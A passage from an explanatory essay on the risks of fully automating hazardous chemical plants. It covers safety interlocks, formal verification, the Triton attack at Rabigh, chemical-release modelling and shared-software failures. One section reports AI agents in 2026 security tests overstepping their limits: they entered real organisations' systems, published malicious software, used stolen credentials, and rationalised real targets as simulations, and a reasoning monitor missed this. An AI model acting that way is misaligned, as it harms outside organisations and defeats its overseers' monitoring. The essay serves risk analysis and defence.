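Process-safety engineers can answer that these accidents show what happens without independent protection. The same fault hurt nobody on the Therac-20, which had the hardware interlocks that the Therac-25 lacked. Perrow's argument is also weaker for simple devices, because a relief valve or a relay can interact with the rest of a plant in only a few ways.

According to Process Engineering's *Buncefield board demands major safety changes*, the official investigators wanted every depot like Buncefield to have a system that automatically stops the supply to an overfull tank. The system was to have its own level detection, logic and means of stopping the flow, all fully independent of the tank's gauge. The investigators also asked companies to review how they maintain and test this equipment. The switch's manufacturer made a simpler change, adding a pin that keeps the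 lever from dropping too far, so that safety no longer depended on a padlock.

HSE similarly counts everything a safety function needs as part of the safety system, including utilities such as electricity and compressed air. The reactor's cooling interlock therefore includes the pump that supplies the water, and a company applying this definition would check the pump as carefully as the thermometer.

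The reply is convincing for the Therac-25 and reasonably so for Buncefield. It is weakest for Bhopal, where the safeguards were already separate and diverse, and designing them to be more separate would not have made the company switch them on. Their upkeep would also have had to be independent, with different people responsible for different safeguards and someone outside the production department able to stop the plant when too many were out of service.

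Full automation could help with part of this, because software could stop a plant from making or accepting more MIC when a thermometer showed that the refrigeration was off or a sensor found no pilot flame at the flare. The software would still apply that rule after five months, when a crew might have got used to the missing safeguard. But stopping production at Bhopal would not have cooled the MIC already in the tank, and a company short of money could have told its engineers to remove the rule. Software also cannot detect a fault that no sensor measures. Nobody had fitted a sensor for a missing padlock, but a person who knew what the padlock was for could have seen that it was gone.

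### Proving that software is correct

A newer remedy is to prove mathematically that the safety software contains no errors of a given kind. Ordinary testing tries only a sample of cases. If an interlock reads three thermometers that can each report 65,536 values, there are about 280 trillion combinations. A computer testing a million a second would need about nine years to try them all, even ignoring the order in which readings arrive. In formal verification, someone states a property in precise logical terms, such as "whenever two of the three readings exceed 80 °C, the program cuts the power to the feed valve". A proof that the software has this property covers every combination at once, and a separate program checks each step of the proof.

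Until recently, formal verification took so much expert work that few companies attempted it. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported in October that its AI model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the project's output at a billion lines of Rocq, a language for writing proofs. That is more than a person could read, but nobody needs to read it because a program checks the proofs.

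Software proofs that take little work to produce could be very useful in a hazardous plant. The program in an interlock is much smaller and simpler than an AI controller, so it is a better candidate for verification. A company could also repeat the proof after every modification and catch some of the kind of errors HSE found in changes made after commissioning.

The published proofs cover much less than the safety of a plant. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they concern 239 small test programs, inputs below 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. Within those limits, the programs will finish without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of their own internal checks. The Therac-25's software could kill someone without crashing. Its fault arose when two tasks used the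 same data at the same time, whereas the test programs run one task at a time. A proof could in principle have exposed the fault, but only if someone had chosen the right property to prove, such as that the strong beam never turns on unless the filter is in place.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, write in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes getting the specification and the model right. If an engineer specifies the wrong temperature limit, say 180 °C, an AI can still produce a valid proof that the interlock always trips above it. The batch reactor's computer would also have passed verification, because its specification required it to leave the valves alone. Tolmach and Klaus point out, however, that writing a formal specification makes people state their assumptions, which can expose some of these mistakes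 before anyone attempts a proof.

Proofs alone could have prevented at most about a third of HSE's 34 incidents. Errors in design and implementation caused 15% of them, and later changes caused another 20%. Proofs would have prevented all of these only if every error had been in the software and a proof had caught it. The real share would be lower, because some of the errors must have been in the hardware or in the instructions for the change.

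A proof about an interlock's program also doesn't cover anything beyond the electrical signal to the valve. If the valve has seized, the feed will keep flowing even if the program cuts the power at the right moment. In the earlier example, hidden equipment faults alone gave the single-channel interlock a failure probability of about 0.009, and perfect software would not change that figure.

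## Can an attacker defeat control and protection together?

Proving that an interlock's program is correct does not protect a plant once an attacker has replaced that program. In 2017, hackers gained the ability to replace such a program at a refinery in Saudi Arabia, and could also reach the systems that ran the process. They caused two shutdowns but no accident. Whether a later attacker could do worse depends on why the plant stayed safe and on what AI has made easier since.

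### Damage behind a normal display

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, was the first well-known malware designed to damage industrial equipment. It altered the programs that controlled centrifuges at Natanz, where Iran enriched uranium, and made the machines fail while the operators' displays showed normal readings. Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues note in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) that the worm spread indiscriminately, even to networks with no outside connection, but attacked only systems that matched its target. Draft Japanese guidelines for infrastructure companies, summarised by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, now include a warning that closed networks are "not necessarily safe".

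An operator watching those displays had as little reason to suspect a problem as one watching a falsified 60 °C reading in the imagined reactor. An AI supervisor relying on the same false readings would have the same difficulty, although it might notice an inconsistency among them that the attackers had overlooked.

Stuxnet posed little danger to the public, because a centrifuge holds very little gas, at less than atmospheric pressure. A refinery holds far more material that can burn, explode or poison people.

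### Two shutdowns at Rabigh

Petro Rabigh, on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, is one of the largest refining and petrochemical complexes in the world. In 2019, E&E News reconstructed the intrusion there from interviews and unpublished documents. The hackers entered the company's office network through a poorly configured firewall, then reached the network that housed the safety systems. A case study by Idaho National Laboratory puts their first access no later than May 2017. Jeffries and colleagues cite an estimate that the hackers had been in the office network for at least a year before they reached the safety controllers.

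On 2 June the hackers accidentally shut down one of those controllers, and part of the plant stopped, although everything seemed to be working normally. Specialists from Schneider Electric, which makes the controllers, tested the unit on site and then in their laboratory, but found nothing very unusual. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the engineers blamed a mechanical failure. The refinery restarted after seven days with the hackers still in its network.

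At 7.43 p.m. on 4 August, the safety system shut equipment down again. E&E News reports that two emergency shutdown systems activated, while Idaho National Laboratory counts six controllers. Each controller has three processors that check one another, and they had failed a check that their programs matched. The engineers on the weekend shift saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor, probably because the fault was in the safety system and not in the process.

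This time the engineers looked beyond the controllers and found unusual communications between the office network and the workstations that served the plant. Saudi Aramco, which owned 37.5% of the company, sent a team led by the security specialist Julian Gutmanis, which found the files later named Triton and much other malware. At first nobody could rule out a malicious employee. The hackers deleted traces of their work, then fought to keep their access while the company tried to remove them.

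The outage lasted ten days. Security companies did not fully understand the malware until November. The US Treasury blamed a Russian research institute in 2020, and two years later the Department of Justice charged one of the institute's programmers.

Nobody has established what the hackers ultimately wanted. People who spoke to E&E News thought the hackers caused the August shutdown by mistake and had meant to keep their access and wait. Gutmanis said the worst case was explosions and a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide.

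### What protected Rabigh

The safety controllers stopped the plant twice without anyone's help. Operators who saw nothing wrong could not have stopped it. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an analysis of Triton (also called TRISIS) by the security company Dragos, points out that an intruder can compromise a safety system's security without making the plant unsafe, as long as the system still fails safe.

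The hackers' own errors also helped, because they caused glitches that revealed Triton. Without those glitches, it could have stayed in the controllers unnoticed, and an attacker could then have changed the conditions under which the controllers act and pushed the process into danger. Self-checks are good at finding random faults, but attackers can study a check and try again. Jeffries and colleagues report that researchers have since confirmed in test environments that Triton could do physical damage.

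Each controller at Rabigh also had a physical key switch that blocked program changes over the network when set to "run". Dragos found that staff had left the switch in "program" mode during normal operation, the same kind of error as the missing padlock at Buncefield.

This barrier would be inconvenient at an unstaffed plant, because a technician would have to travel to the site and turn the key for every legitimate change. A company might leave the key in program mode so that its engineers could work from an office. Jeffries and colleagues recommend an alarm that sounds whenever a safety system enters program mode. An unstaffed plant would need this alarm even more than Rabigh did.

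After the June shutdown, people restarted the plant with a hacker still in its safety system. Their diagnosis of a random fault was wrong, but it was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. Suppose random faults cause an unexplained trip once every ten years, and a hacker gets into the safety system once a century and has an even chance of tripping it by accident. Hackers would then cause only about 5% of unexplained trips.

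Random faults would cause a second trip within two months less than 2% of the time. If a hacker who is still in the system again has a 50% chance of causing one, a second trip raises the probability that a hacker is responsible to about 60%. A company could decide in advance to keep the plant shut after a second unexplained trip until security specialists have examined it.

Such a rule would matter most in a fully automated plant. Software that restarted the process whenever the readings looked normal would have repeated the June mistake in minutes instead of a week. The safety system at Rabigh could stop the plant, but people had to investigate why it had stopped and reject the first explanation.

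However, investigators from outside the plant found the intrusion, not the operators in its control room. The Rabigh case is therefore stronger evidence for having specialists on call, and giving them time to work, than for having someone watch the screens.

Software might also have found the hackers earlier. Idaho National Laboratory identified 41 signs of the intrusion that preceded the August shutdown, and judged that staff had a better chance of noticing 14 of them during the previous 90 days. Searching network records for such signs is tedious, but a program can do it at any hour. The laboratory estimates that the company could have understood the attack in less than ten days if someone had recognised and investigated those signs.

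### Attacks up to late 2026

Other attackers have reached industrial controllers without interfering with a safety system. In December 2016, the Crashoverride malware disabled a major substation north of Kyiv. The attacks on the Polish heat and power plant and the Minnesota water systems disrupted services until staff restored them.

In August 2026 a cyberattack reportedly shut down a British power plant for four days. The security company TrendAI describes the plant as relatively small, and the government said the wider energy system was never at risk. Much about the incident remains unclear, including how far the attackers got.

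Neither these attacks nor those at Natanz and Rabigh caused a publicly reported release of hazardous material. The best-known attack that did release something harmful was carried out by an insider in Maroochy Shire, Australia, in 2000. A man who had worked for the contractor that installed a sewage control system there used the system to spill about 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks and rivers.

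The absence of recent releases is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the risk is negligible. Ginter and colleagues counted 133 attacks with physical consequences in 2024 and 2025 together. Even if none of them released hazardous material, the true share of such attacks that cause a release could be as high as about 2%. At the 2025 rate of attacks, that would mean roughly one release a year. Most of those attackers wanted ransoms, so their record is also a poor guide to what a hostile state could do if it tried to cause a release.

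### AI models in real systems

AI could let less skilled people carry out attacks that once needed a team like the one at Rabigh. It has also made unintended intrusions possible.

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models entered real organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left it connected.

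In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository that programmers use. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite clear evidence that they were real. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger evidence that they were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

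The other models made different errors. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that the systems were real, but it carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns.

Anthropic calls the two recurring problems biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic also tested software that monitors a model's written reasoning. The software missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's reasoning that the target was simulated.

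Models other than Anthropic's did this too. On 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* found that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one security challenge. That same month, around 700 OpenAI agents were involved in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that Hugging Face took days to detect the attack.

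None of these incidents involved an industrial plant. The models were working on hacking exercises with some or all of their usual safeguards removed, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Still, a company that gives an AI agent a broad goal and wide access to a plant's network has put a system capable of hacking inside its own firewall. Koelemij's rule that AI must not be able to alter shutdown logic is therefore also a security measure.

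Confusion between real and simulated systems could be especially dangerous at a plant, because engineers train and test AI on simulators before connecting it to real equipment. An agent that mistook the live reactor for its simulator might try something it would otherwise avoid. The AI at Yokkaichi is much less exposed to this problem because it can only adjust two valves.

### Tests on simulated and real equipment

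AISI also measures how well models attack simulated networks, including Cooling Tower, which represents industrial operational technology. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network was small and undefended, and the model began with access to it.

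A better-defended simulation, Zero Energy, represents a company's office and research network and contains no industrial equipment. It is still relevant to plants because the hackers at Rabigh came in through the office network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while an older one always failed.

Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the newer model's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The simulation had automatic defences but nobody, human or AI, responding to the attack, and a mistake in its set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Even so, the cost is strikingly low compared with the attack at Rabigh, where the hackers took months and, in the view of Schneider Electric's head of cybersecurity, had "unlimited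 resources".

Security companies have run tests closer to a real plant. Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on industrial systems, making 2,520 attempts in total. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models produced a complete plan about 90% of the time. Three others that Frenos also considered among the most advanced did so only 18% to 32% of the time. The rate was 36% for the best model that anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Frenos did not name the models, and a plan that looks complete may still fail at a real plant.

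The consultancy Booz Allen went further and let AI models act in an isolated laboratory with industrial equipment. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. In one case, a model got from the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. Both firms sell security services and benefit from concern about such attacks, but their results are consistent with AISI's.

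AI also helps defenders, who can use it to find flaws in their software before attackers do. But a plant benefits only when its owner installs the fixes. Sabin notes that testing and upgrading industrial systems can interrupt services that operators need to keep running. A plant might therefore run for months with a publicly known flaw.

Attackers exploit only a small share of the flaws that become public, but AI is finding many more of them. If the share stays the same, the number exploited will rise in proportion. Triton also relied on a flaw that was unknown until investigators found it, so a company that had installed every available patch would still have been vulnerable.

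### Access is not the same as knowledge

Many engineers reply that breaking into a plant's computers is much easier than using them to cause a particular accident. Dragos made this argument soon after Triton became public. To cause damage, an attacker has to know where in the process disabling a safeguard would lead to a destructive state that no physical barrier would prevent. Dragos doubted that anyone could learn this by spying on the network alone, and judged that tampering with a safety system was more likely to cause a shutdown. Safety systems also differ from plant to plant, so an attack designed for one will not work unchanged at another.

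Past attacks support this reply. The hackers at Rabigh had time, money and a detailed understanding of the safety controllers. The only physical effects they are known to have caused were two shutdowns, which they probably did not want. The man who spilled the sewage in Maroochy Shire had helped to install the system he attacked.

How much an attacker needs to know depends on the plant. Wrecking a furnace in a precise way may take months of study, but any chemist would recognise the danger of a large vessel of reacting chemicals that must be cooled without interruption. Inherently safer design makes an attack harder, because a plant with a small stock of hazardous material and no tendency towards runaway reactions offers few easy ways to cause a disaster.

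Full automation also puts more of the knowledge an attacker needs on computers. An experienced operator's understanding of a column is hard to steal, but a company that replaces the operator has to put that understanding into models, simulators and written procedures. A hacker who copied these files could learn about the plant without visiting it, so the company should protect them as carefully as the controls.

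Booz Allen's test suggests that AI can also supply some of the missing knowledge, since the models were working on unfamiliar systems. But moving equipment in a laboratory is much easier than causing a loss of containment at a plant with working relief valves.

The reactor calculation can show how much this matters. It assumed that every intruder wanted to cause a runaway reaction and knew how. The first column below assumes that only one in ten has both the intent and the knowledge. The second assumes that AI makes intrusions ten times as frequent and raises that share to one in two. All these rates are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the relief valve is large enough for the reaction.

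| | Before capable AI | With capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions per year that reach both systems | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Share that produce a runaway reaction | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Relief valve's PFD | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Burst vessels per year | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Burst vessels per year with a hardwired relay | 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The attackers' ignorance of the process makes the reactor ten times safer in the first column but only twice as safe in the second. Together, the two changes make the vessel burst fifty times as often, once in 2,000 years instead of once in 100,000. The relay cuts the rate a hundredfold in both columns, however much the attackers know.

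A company can test a relay, but it cannot test what an unknown attacker knows or find out when that knowledge changes. Marszal's review avoids this problem by not counting an attacker's ignorance as a safeguard.

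## How large could the harm be?

If a runaway reaction got past every safeguard in the imagined reactor, it would burst one vessel. A disaster for one city would kill thousands of people within a few kilometres of a plant, as happened at Bhopal. The National Academies' *Terrorism and the Chemical Infrastructure* (2006) puts the immediate deaths there at 3,000 to 7,000. A global catastrophe would kill millions of people in many countries, and the harm would need some way to spread far beyond the plant where it began. The critics' argument requires only that a disaster for one city be possible, and Bhopal showed that it is.

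### What limits a chemical release

A plant cannot release more than it holds, and a gas becomes less concentrated as it mixes with air. In 2015 and 2016 US government scientists measured how quickly this happens by releasing between 5 and 20 tons of chlorine at a time in the Utah desert. Fox (2019), in *Jack Rabbit II*, gives the highest concentrations they recorded in the 20-ton trial:

| Distance downwind | Highest concentration (parts per million) |
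|---|---|
| 85 m | 61,000 |
| 200 m | 29,000 |
| 1 km | 1,900 |
| 2 km | 1,300 |
| 5 km | 300 |
| 11 km | 100 |

The peak chlorine concentration fell about 600-fold over 11 kilometres. That dilution does not make 11 kilometres a safe distance, because US workplace guidance treats 10 parts per million of chlorine as immediately dangerous. But these figures are peak concentrations, and the ground was flat and open.

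The weather determines how quickly the gas disperses and who is in its path. Calm, stable air, which is common on clear nights, keeps the gas concentrated, while a stronger wind dilutes it faster.

The number of people exposed then depends on how densely populated the area is and whether anyone warns them in time. Suppose a cloud stays dangerous over 10 square kilometres. It would have 50,000 people in its path in a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre, and 200 in farmland with 20 people per square kilometre. If a warning gets nine in ten of those 50,000 out of the way in time, 5,000 are still exposed.

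Automation could give people less warning of an accident. At Buncefield, drivers and passers-by told the staff about the vapour cloud, and at an unstaffed plant they would have had nobody to tell. An attacker who hacked the control system might also suppress the alarm that would have alerted the town.

### Official worst cases

American sites that hold more than a set quantity of any of 140 listed chemicals have to estimate their worst case for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They work out how far a release could travel, draw a circle of that radius around the site, and count the people who live inside it. Gottron and Shea (2020), in *RMP Facilities in the United States as of December 2019*, sorted the sites for Congress:

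| People living inside the circle | Sites |
|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 5,318 |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 4,075 |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | 2,145 |
| 100,000 to 999,999 | 362 |
| 1 million or more | 83 |

Texas had 35 of the 83 sites in the last row. A congressional report that CBS News covered around 2005 had put the number of plants near a million or more people at 106 to 111.

These figures count the people in a circle around each site and are not forecasts of deaths. Gottron and Shea consider it unlikely that one release would affect everyone in the circle, because the wind carries the gas in one direction. If a cloud spreads through an angle of 30 degrees, it covers a twelfth of the circle. With 1.2 million people spread evenly around the site, about 100,000 would be under it.

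Many of those 100,000 people would escape serious harm. The National Safety Council's *Evaluating Chemical Hazards in the Community* (1999) explains that most people could breathe the concentration at the edge of the circle for an hour without irreversible effects or symptoms that would stop them from leaving.

The rules also combine several unlucky assumptions. The largest vessel loses all its toxic gas within ten minutes, and every safeguard that needs power or a person fails. Passive barriers such as containment walls may count only if they would probably survive the accident. EPA's *Atmospheric conditions used for off-site consequence analyses* sets the wind at 1.5 metres a second, about walking pace, in very stable air, unless the site can prove its weather is never that calm.

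At that speed the cloud takes 11 minutes to travel a kilometre and more than seven hours to reach 25 miles, the greatest distance a site has to calculate. People that far away would have hours to leave, and the weather would probably change before the gas arrived. The National Safety Council warns that estimates beyond six miles are particularly uncertain.

Estimated deaths are therefore much lower than the populations in the circles. CBS News reported that Robert Stephan, a senior Homeland Security official, expected a worst-case chemical release to kill fewer than 10,000 people and sicken 40,000. In a US planning scenario reproduced by Brookings (2016), terrorists blow up a chlorine tank and 17,500 people die.

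Even those figures may be too high. *Comparing Results of Two Chlorine Release Field Experiments*, by Hanna, Britter and colleagues, describes an earlier test of six computer models on three American rail accidents that released large amounts of chlorine. The models agreed fairly well with one another, but they implied many more casualties than occurred, and at much greater distances. The real casualties were few, with fewer than ten deaths in each accident, and all were within a few hundred metres of the release. The gas may have reacted with soil and plants or collected in hollows, or the assumed link between concentration and injury may be wrong. Buildings also shielded people.

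HSE compared its own model of how the gas spreads with the large Utah trials and found the predictions reliable. If the models do predict the spread well, most of the overestimate probably comes from the later steps, such as assuming that everyone is outdoors.

Typical accidents are smaller still. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) counts 147 reportable accidents in 2014 and 81 in 2023, a fall from about 12 to 7 per 1,000 registered sites. The agency credits the sites' prevention programmes, but a critic quoted in Inside Climate News' *Chemical Accidents Rise, Analysis Shows, as Trump Administration Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* says the data cannot show the cause. According to the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Risk Management Programs* (2026), 335 accidents from 2014 to 2023, about 27% of the total, had effects beyond the site, such as injuries,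 evacuations or orders to stay indoors.

None of them killed thousands of people. But ten years without such a disaster only shows, with 95% confidence, that they happen nationally no more than about once every three years on average, so the worst cases still matter for planning.

The official worst case is too mild for an automated plant in one respect, because it covers only the largest single vessel or pipe. An intruder or a faulty program that controlled a whole site might empty several vessels on the same night.

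### Many plants at once

Even if the amount of hazardous material at one plant limits the harm it can do, the total harm could be greater if many plants failed together. This could happen if they ran the same software.

Something similar has already happened to ordinary computers. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows machines. The update made CrowdStrike's program try to read a 21st value where there were only 20, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then the update had disabled about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, yet airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

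No attacker was involved, and the customers had installed the program to make their systems safer. Many of the machines could not restart on their own, so technicians had to repair them one at a time, often by hand. If this happened at an unstaffed plant, it would have to wait for someone to arrive, as would every other plant that used the same software.

No toxic release was publicly linked to the outage. A crashed computer stops sending commands, and a well-designed plant then shuts down. Shutting down 100 plants would still carry some danger, because they would all have to restart. At the rate assumed earlier, one burst vessel per 10,000 restarts, the chance of a burst among the 100 plants would be about 1%. A faulty update that left the computers running but made them send wrong commands would be much worse.

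The table shows how faults shared between plants change the risk. It assumes 100 similar plants, each with a 1% chance a year of a fault that starts a runaway reaction and disables the interlock. That rate is far too high for a real plant, but the pattern is the same at lower rates. In the first row, each plant has its own faults. In the second, a single fault hits all 100 plants or none. The third adds a relief valve at every plant, and each valve fails independently one time in 100.

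| | Average releases a year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of ten or more in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate faults | 1 | 63% | 1 in 13 million |
| One shared fault | 1 | 1% | 1 in 100 |
| One shared fault, with relief valves | 0.01 | 0.6% | About 1 in a billion |

The first two rows have the same average, but with separate faults the country has a release in most years and almost never has ten in one year. With the shared fault, on average, 99 years out of 100 have no releases and the other has 100 at once. A long period without releases would look like proof that the software was safe, even if the fault was still there.

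Even if only 5% of each plant's risk came from the common fault, ten or more releases in a year would be over 6,000 times as likely as they would be if the plants' faults were all separate.

Relief valves do not run the shared program, so a bad update that started a runaway reaction in all 100 reactors would burst only one vessel on average. The valves would not give this protection if the reaction were too violent for them, or if one contractor had set them all wrongly.

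Companies can also update one plant first and wait before updating the rest. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases of this kind after the outage. They protect against mistakes that show up quickly, but not against malicious code that does nothing until a chosen date, because every plant will have installed it by then.

If all 83 of the American sites with a million or more people in their circles released their gas on the same night, and each release killed 17,500 people, about 1.45 million would die. That is roughly 0.4% of the US population and far more than any industrial accident has killed. Even this extreme case would be a national catastrophe, but it would not end a civilisation. It would also require the wind to blow towards crowded districts at all 83 sites and every physical barrier to fail.

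Turchin and Denkenberger think that an AI-equipped virus confined to one domain would not cause extinction. They see a possible global catastrophe if many such viruses struck together, or if one could reach nearly all computers and its makers had designed it to do maximum damage. They add that gradual progress in such viruses would give antivirus companies time to prepare, and that people could switch off the most vulnerable systems. However, switching systems off would not help a reactor that still needs its cooling pump.

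There is moderate evidence that this route could lead to a disaster in several cities. Shared software has disabled millions of machines within hours, and the attackers in Minnesota reached more than 30 water systems in one campaign. But no shared fault is publicly known to have caused toxic releases at several plants, and plants differ in equipment, chemistry and physical barriers. The evidence that chemical plants alone could cause a global catastrophe is very weak.

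### Plants that nobody tends

The second route begins with some other disaster, such as a war or a long failure of the electricity grid, that keeps people away from plants for months.

Natural hazards have caused chemical releases on a small scale. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, warns that such hazards can damage sites and release hazardous chemicals into the surrounding communities. In August 2017, floods from Hurricane Harvey cut off the power at Arkema's chemical plant in Crosby, Texas. The plant stored organic peroxides, which break down and catch fire if they get too warm. Workers moved the containers into refrigerated trailers but had to leave as the water rose, and the peroxides later burned. Earthjustice's *A Disaster In The Making* reports that the flood and fire released more than 62,000 pounds of chemicals and 17,000 pounds of particulates.

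Both supporters and critics of automation can cite the Arkema fire. A fully automated plant would have had nobody to carry containers to the trailers. But the workers only delayed the fire, and a smaller stock or a less temperature-sensitive product would have helped more. Nobody died, partly because the authorities had time to evacuate the area.

After a wider collapse, most production would stop within days as raw materials ran out. Springs would close the feed valves wherever the power failed. The remaining danger would come from storage, where some liquids need refrigeration, tanks slowly corrode, and spent nuclear fuel needs cooling. These would fail at different times, and the quantity of material and its dilution would still limit the harm from each release.

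The original disaster would probably kill many more people than the neglected plants. If, for illustration, 600 of the nearly 12,000 registered American sites eventually leaked and killed 100 people each, that would add 60,000 deaths. A food shortage that killed 1% of the US population would kill about 3.4 million people. Turchin and Denkenberger also mention that large-scale infrastructure failure could cause famine, and compare civilisation to a body that a very small intervention can kill.

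Full automation could make recovery harder, since fewer people would know how to make a plant safe by hand. It could also make recovery easier if the plant's software drained or neutralised the hazardous stock while there was still power. There is good evidence that an abandoned plant can burn or leak, but only weak evidence that many such plants would turn a collapse into a global catastrophe, because nobody has observed anything like it and the plants would be only one of many causes of death.

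### Material that spreads by itself

The limits on a chemical release don't apply to contagious material, because it reproduces. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to about a million new cases in the twentieth round of infection. A release that initially infects ten people instead of one reaches that point only three or four rounds sooner. If each person infects 0.8 others on average, an outbreak that starts with one case dies out after about five in total. The size of the outbreak therefore depends mostly on how easily the organism spreads and how people respond, and very little on how much escaped.

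The security writer Bruce Schneier imagined a route of this kind in his 2018 book *Click Here to Kill Everybody*. Hackers have already taken over large numbers of office printers and made them print messages. Schneier asks what would happen if future machines could print biological material and an intruder told them to print a deadly virus. Turchin and Denkenberger raise a similar worry about a device that the genome-sequencing pioneer Craig Venter had recently presented, which could produce a virus from digital instructions without human involvement. They want such technology protected from unauthorised access.

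Automated laboratories have since taken on more biology work. In May 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that its AI system Robin had proposed an existing drug as a possible treatment for a form of blindness. Robin chose the experiments and analysed the results, while people did the laboratory work. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks went further. An AI model designed more than 36,000 experiments to find a cheaper way to make a common test protein, and Ginkgo's robots carried them out. People still handled the chemicals and improved the procedures.

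Neither project worked with a contagious organism or ran without people. Schneier's scenario would need a machine that could make a dangerous organism from start to finish, an intruder who knew what to order, and some way for the product to leave the building. The Ginkgo project shows that AI and robots can already run a long series of experiments, the part of the scenario that has advanced most, but it provides little evidence about the other parts.

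Removing people could improve containment, because an infected worker can carry an organism home. But organisms can also escape in other ways. In 2007 a livestock virus escaped from a research site at Pirbright in England and infected animals on eight farms. Investigators thought it most likely got out through damaged drains. Neither better laboratory software nor a more attentive scientist at the bench would have stopped a leak from poorly maintained pipes.

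The principle of independent protection applies here too. Many companies that make DNA to order check the customer and the requested sequence before they produce anything. Controlling a laboratory's robots does not give an intruder control of that check, unless the laboratory makes its own DNA. A laboratory could also require approval from a person outside its network before its machines start certain kinds of work.

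Past pandemics have killed millions of people, which no chemical release has done. The evidence that an automated facility could start a pandemic is weak and indirect, and no such event is publicly known. Contagion is the only one of the three routes by which a single building could plausibly cause a global catastrophe, so even a small probability deserves attention.

Most automated laboratories can avoid the danger by keeping no contagious material that could harm people, following Kletz's rule that what you don't have can't leak. Laboratories that study dangerous organisms to develop vaccines and treatments have to keep them, so they would have to rely on barriers such as sealed rooms, filters and waste treatment, and on someone to check that those barriers still work.

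## What must be shown before the last operator leaves?

A company that wants to run a hazardous plant with nobody in charge has to persuade someone that the plant will be safe. Critics think the company should have to prove this before the operators leave. Supporters can answer that nobody proved the operators safe either. Who carries the burden of proof matters a great deal, because operating experience alone can't settle the question for either side.

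### What a trial can prove

Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ failures an hour. Its chance of running for *n* hours without failing is e^(−λn). A failure-free trial of that length rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make this chance less than 5%. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/*n*, so after *n* failure-free hours the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*.

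| Record without a failure | Highest failure rate it leaves possible |
|---|---|
| 840 hours, as in the ENEOS trial | One in 280 hours |
| 30 years at one plant | One in 10 years |
| 30,000 plant-years | One in 10,000 years |

Thirty years without a major accident shows only that such accidents happen less than once a decade, whether a crew or software runs the plant.

Reaching 30,000 plant-years would take 1,000 identical plants 30 years. One failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 plant-years. Retraining the AI would restart the count, unless engineers could show that the change did not affect safety. The calculation also assumes that the plants fail independently. If a hidden fault acts only on a particular date, running 1,000 plants for a month reveals no more about it than running one.

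A safety case, which is a documented argument that a plant is safe enough, avoids this problem by dividing the claim into parts. Suppose the imagined reactor may burst at most once in 10,000 years. The company could try to show three things:

- The AI triggers the interlock less than once a year, which takes three years without a trip.
- The interlock fails less than once in 100 demands, which takes about 300 successful tests in a row. A company with 25 similar interlocks, each tested yearly, would need 12 years.
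- The relief valve also fails less than once in 100 demands, which takes another 300 tests.

The three limits, which come from three years of operation and 600 tests, multiply to one burst in 10,000 years. But this assumes that the interlock and the relief valve fail independently, which separate tests cannot show. Direct proof would take about 30,000 demands on both. The case for independence therefore has to rest on how the two are designed and maintained, so a long trial of the AI can't replace a review of the plant around it.

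### Testing on a simulator

A simulator can quickly supply the missing years of operation. If 100 copies each run 1,000 times faster than the real plant, they cover 30,000 plant-years in less than four months. Engineers can also simulate faults that would be too dangerous to cause in the real plant, such as losing the cooling and the stirrer at the same time.

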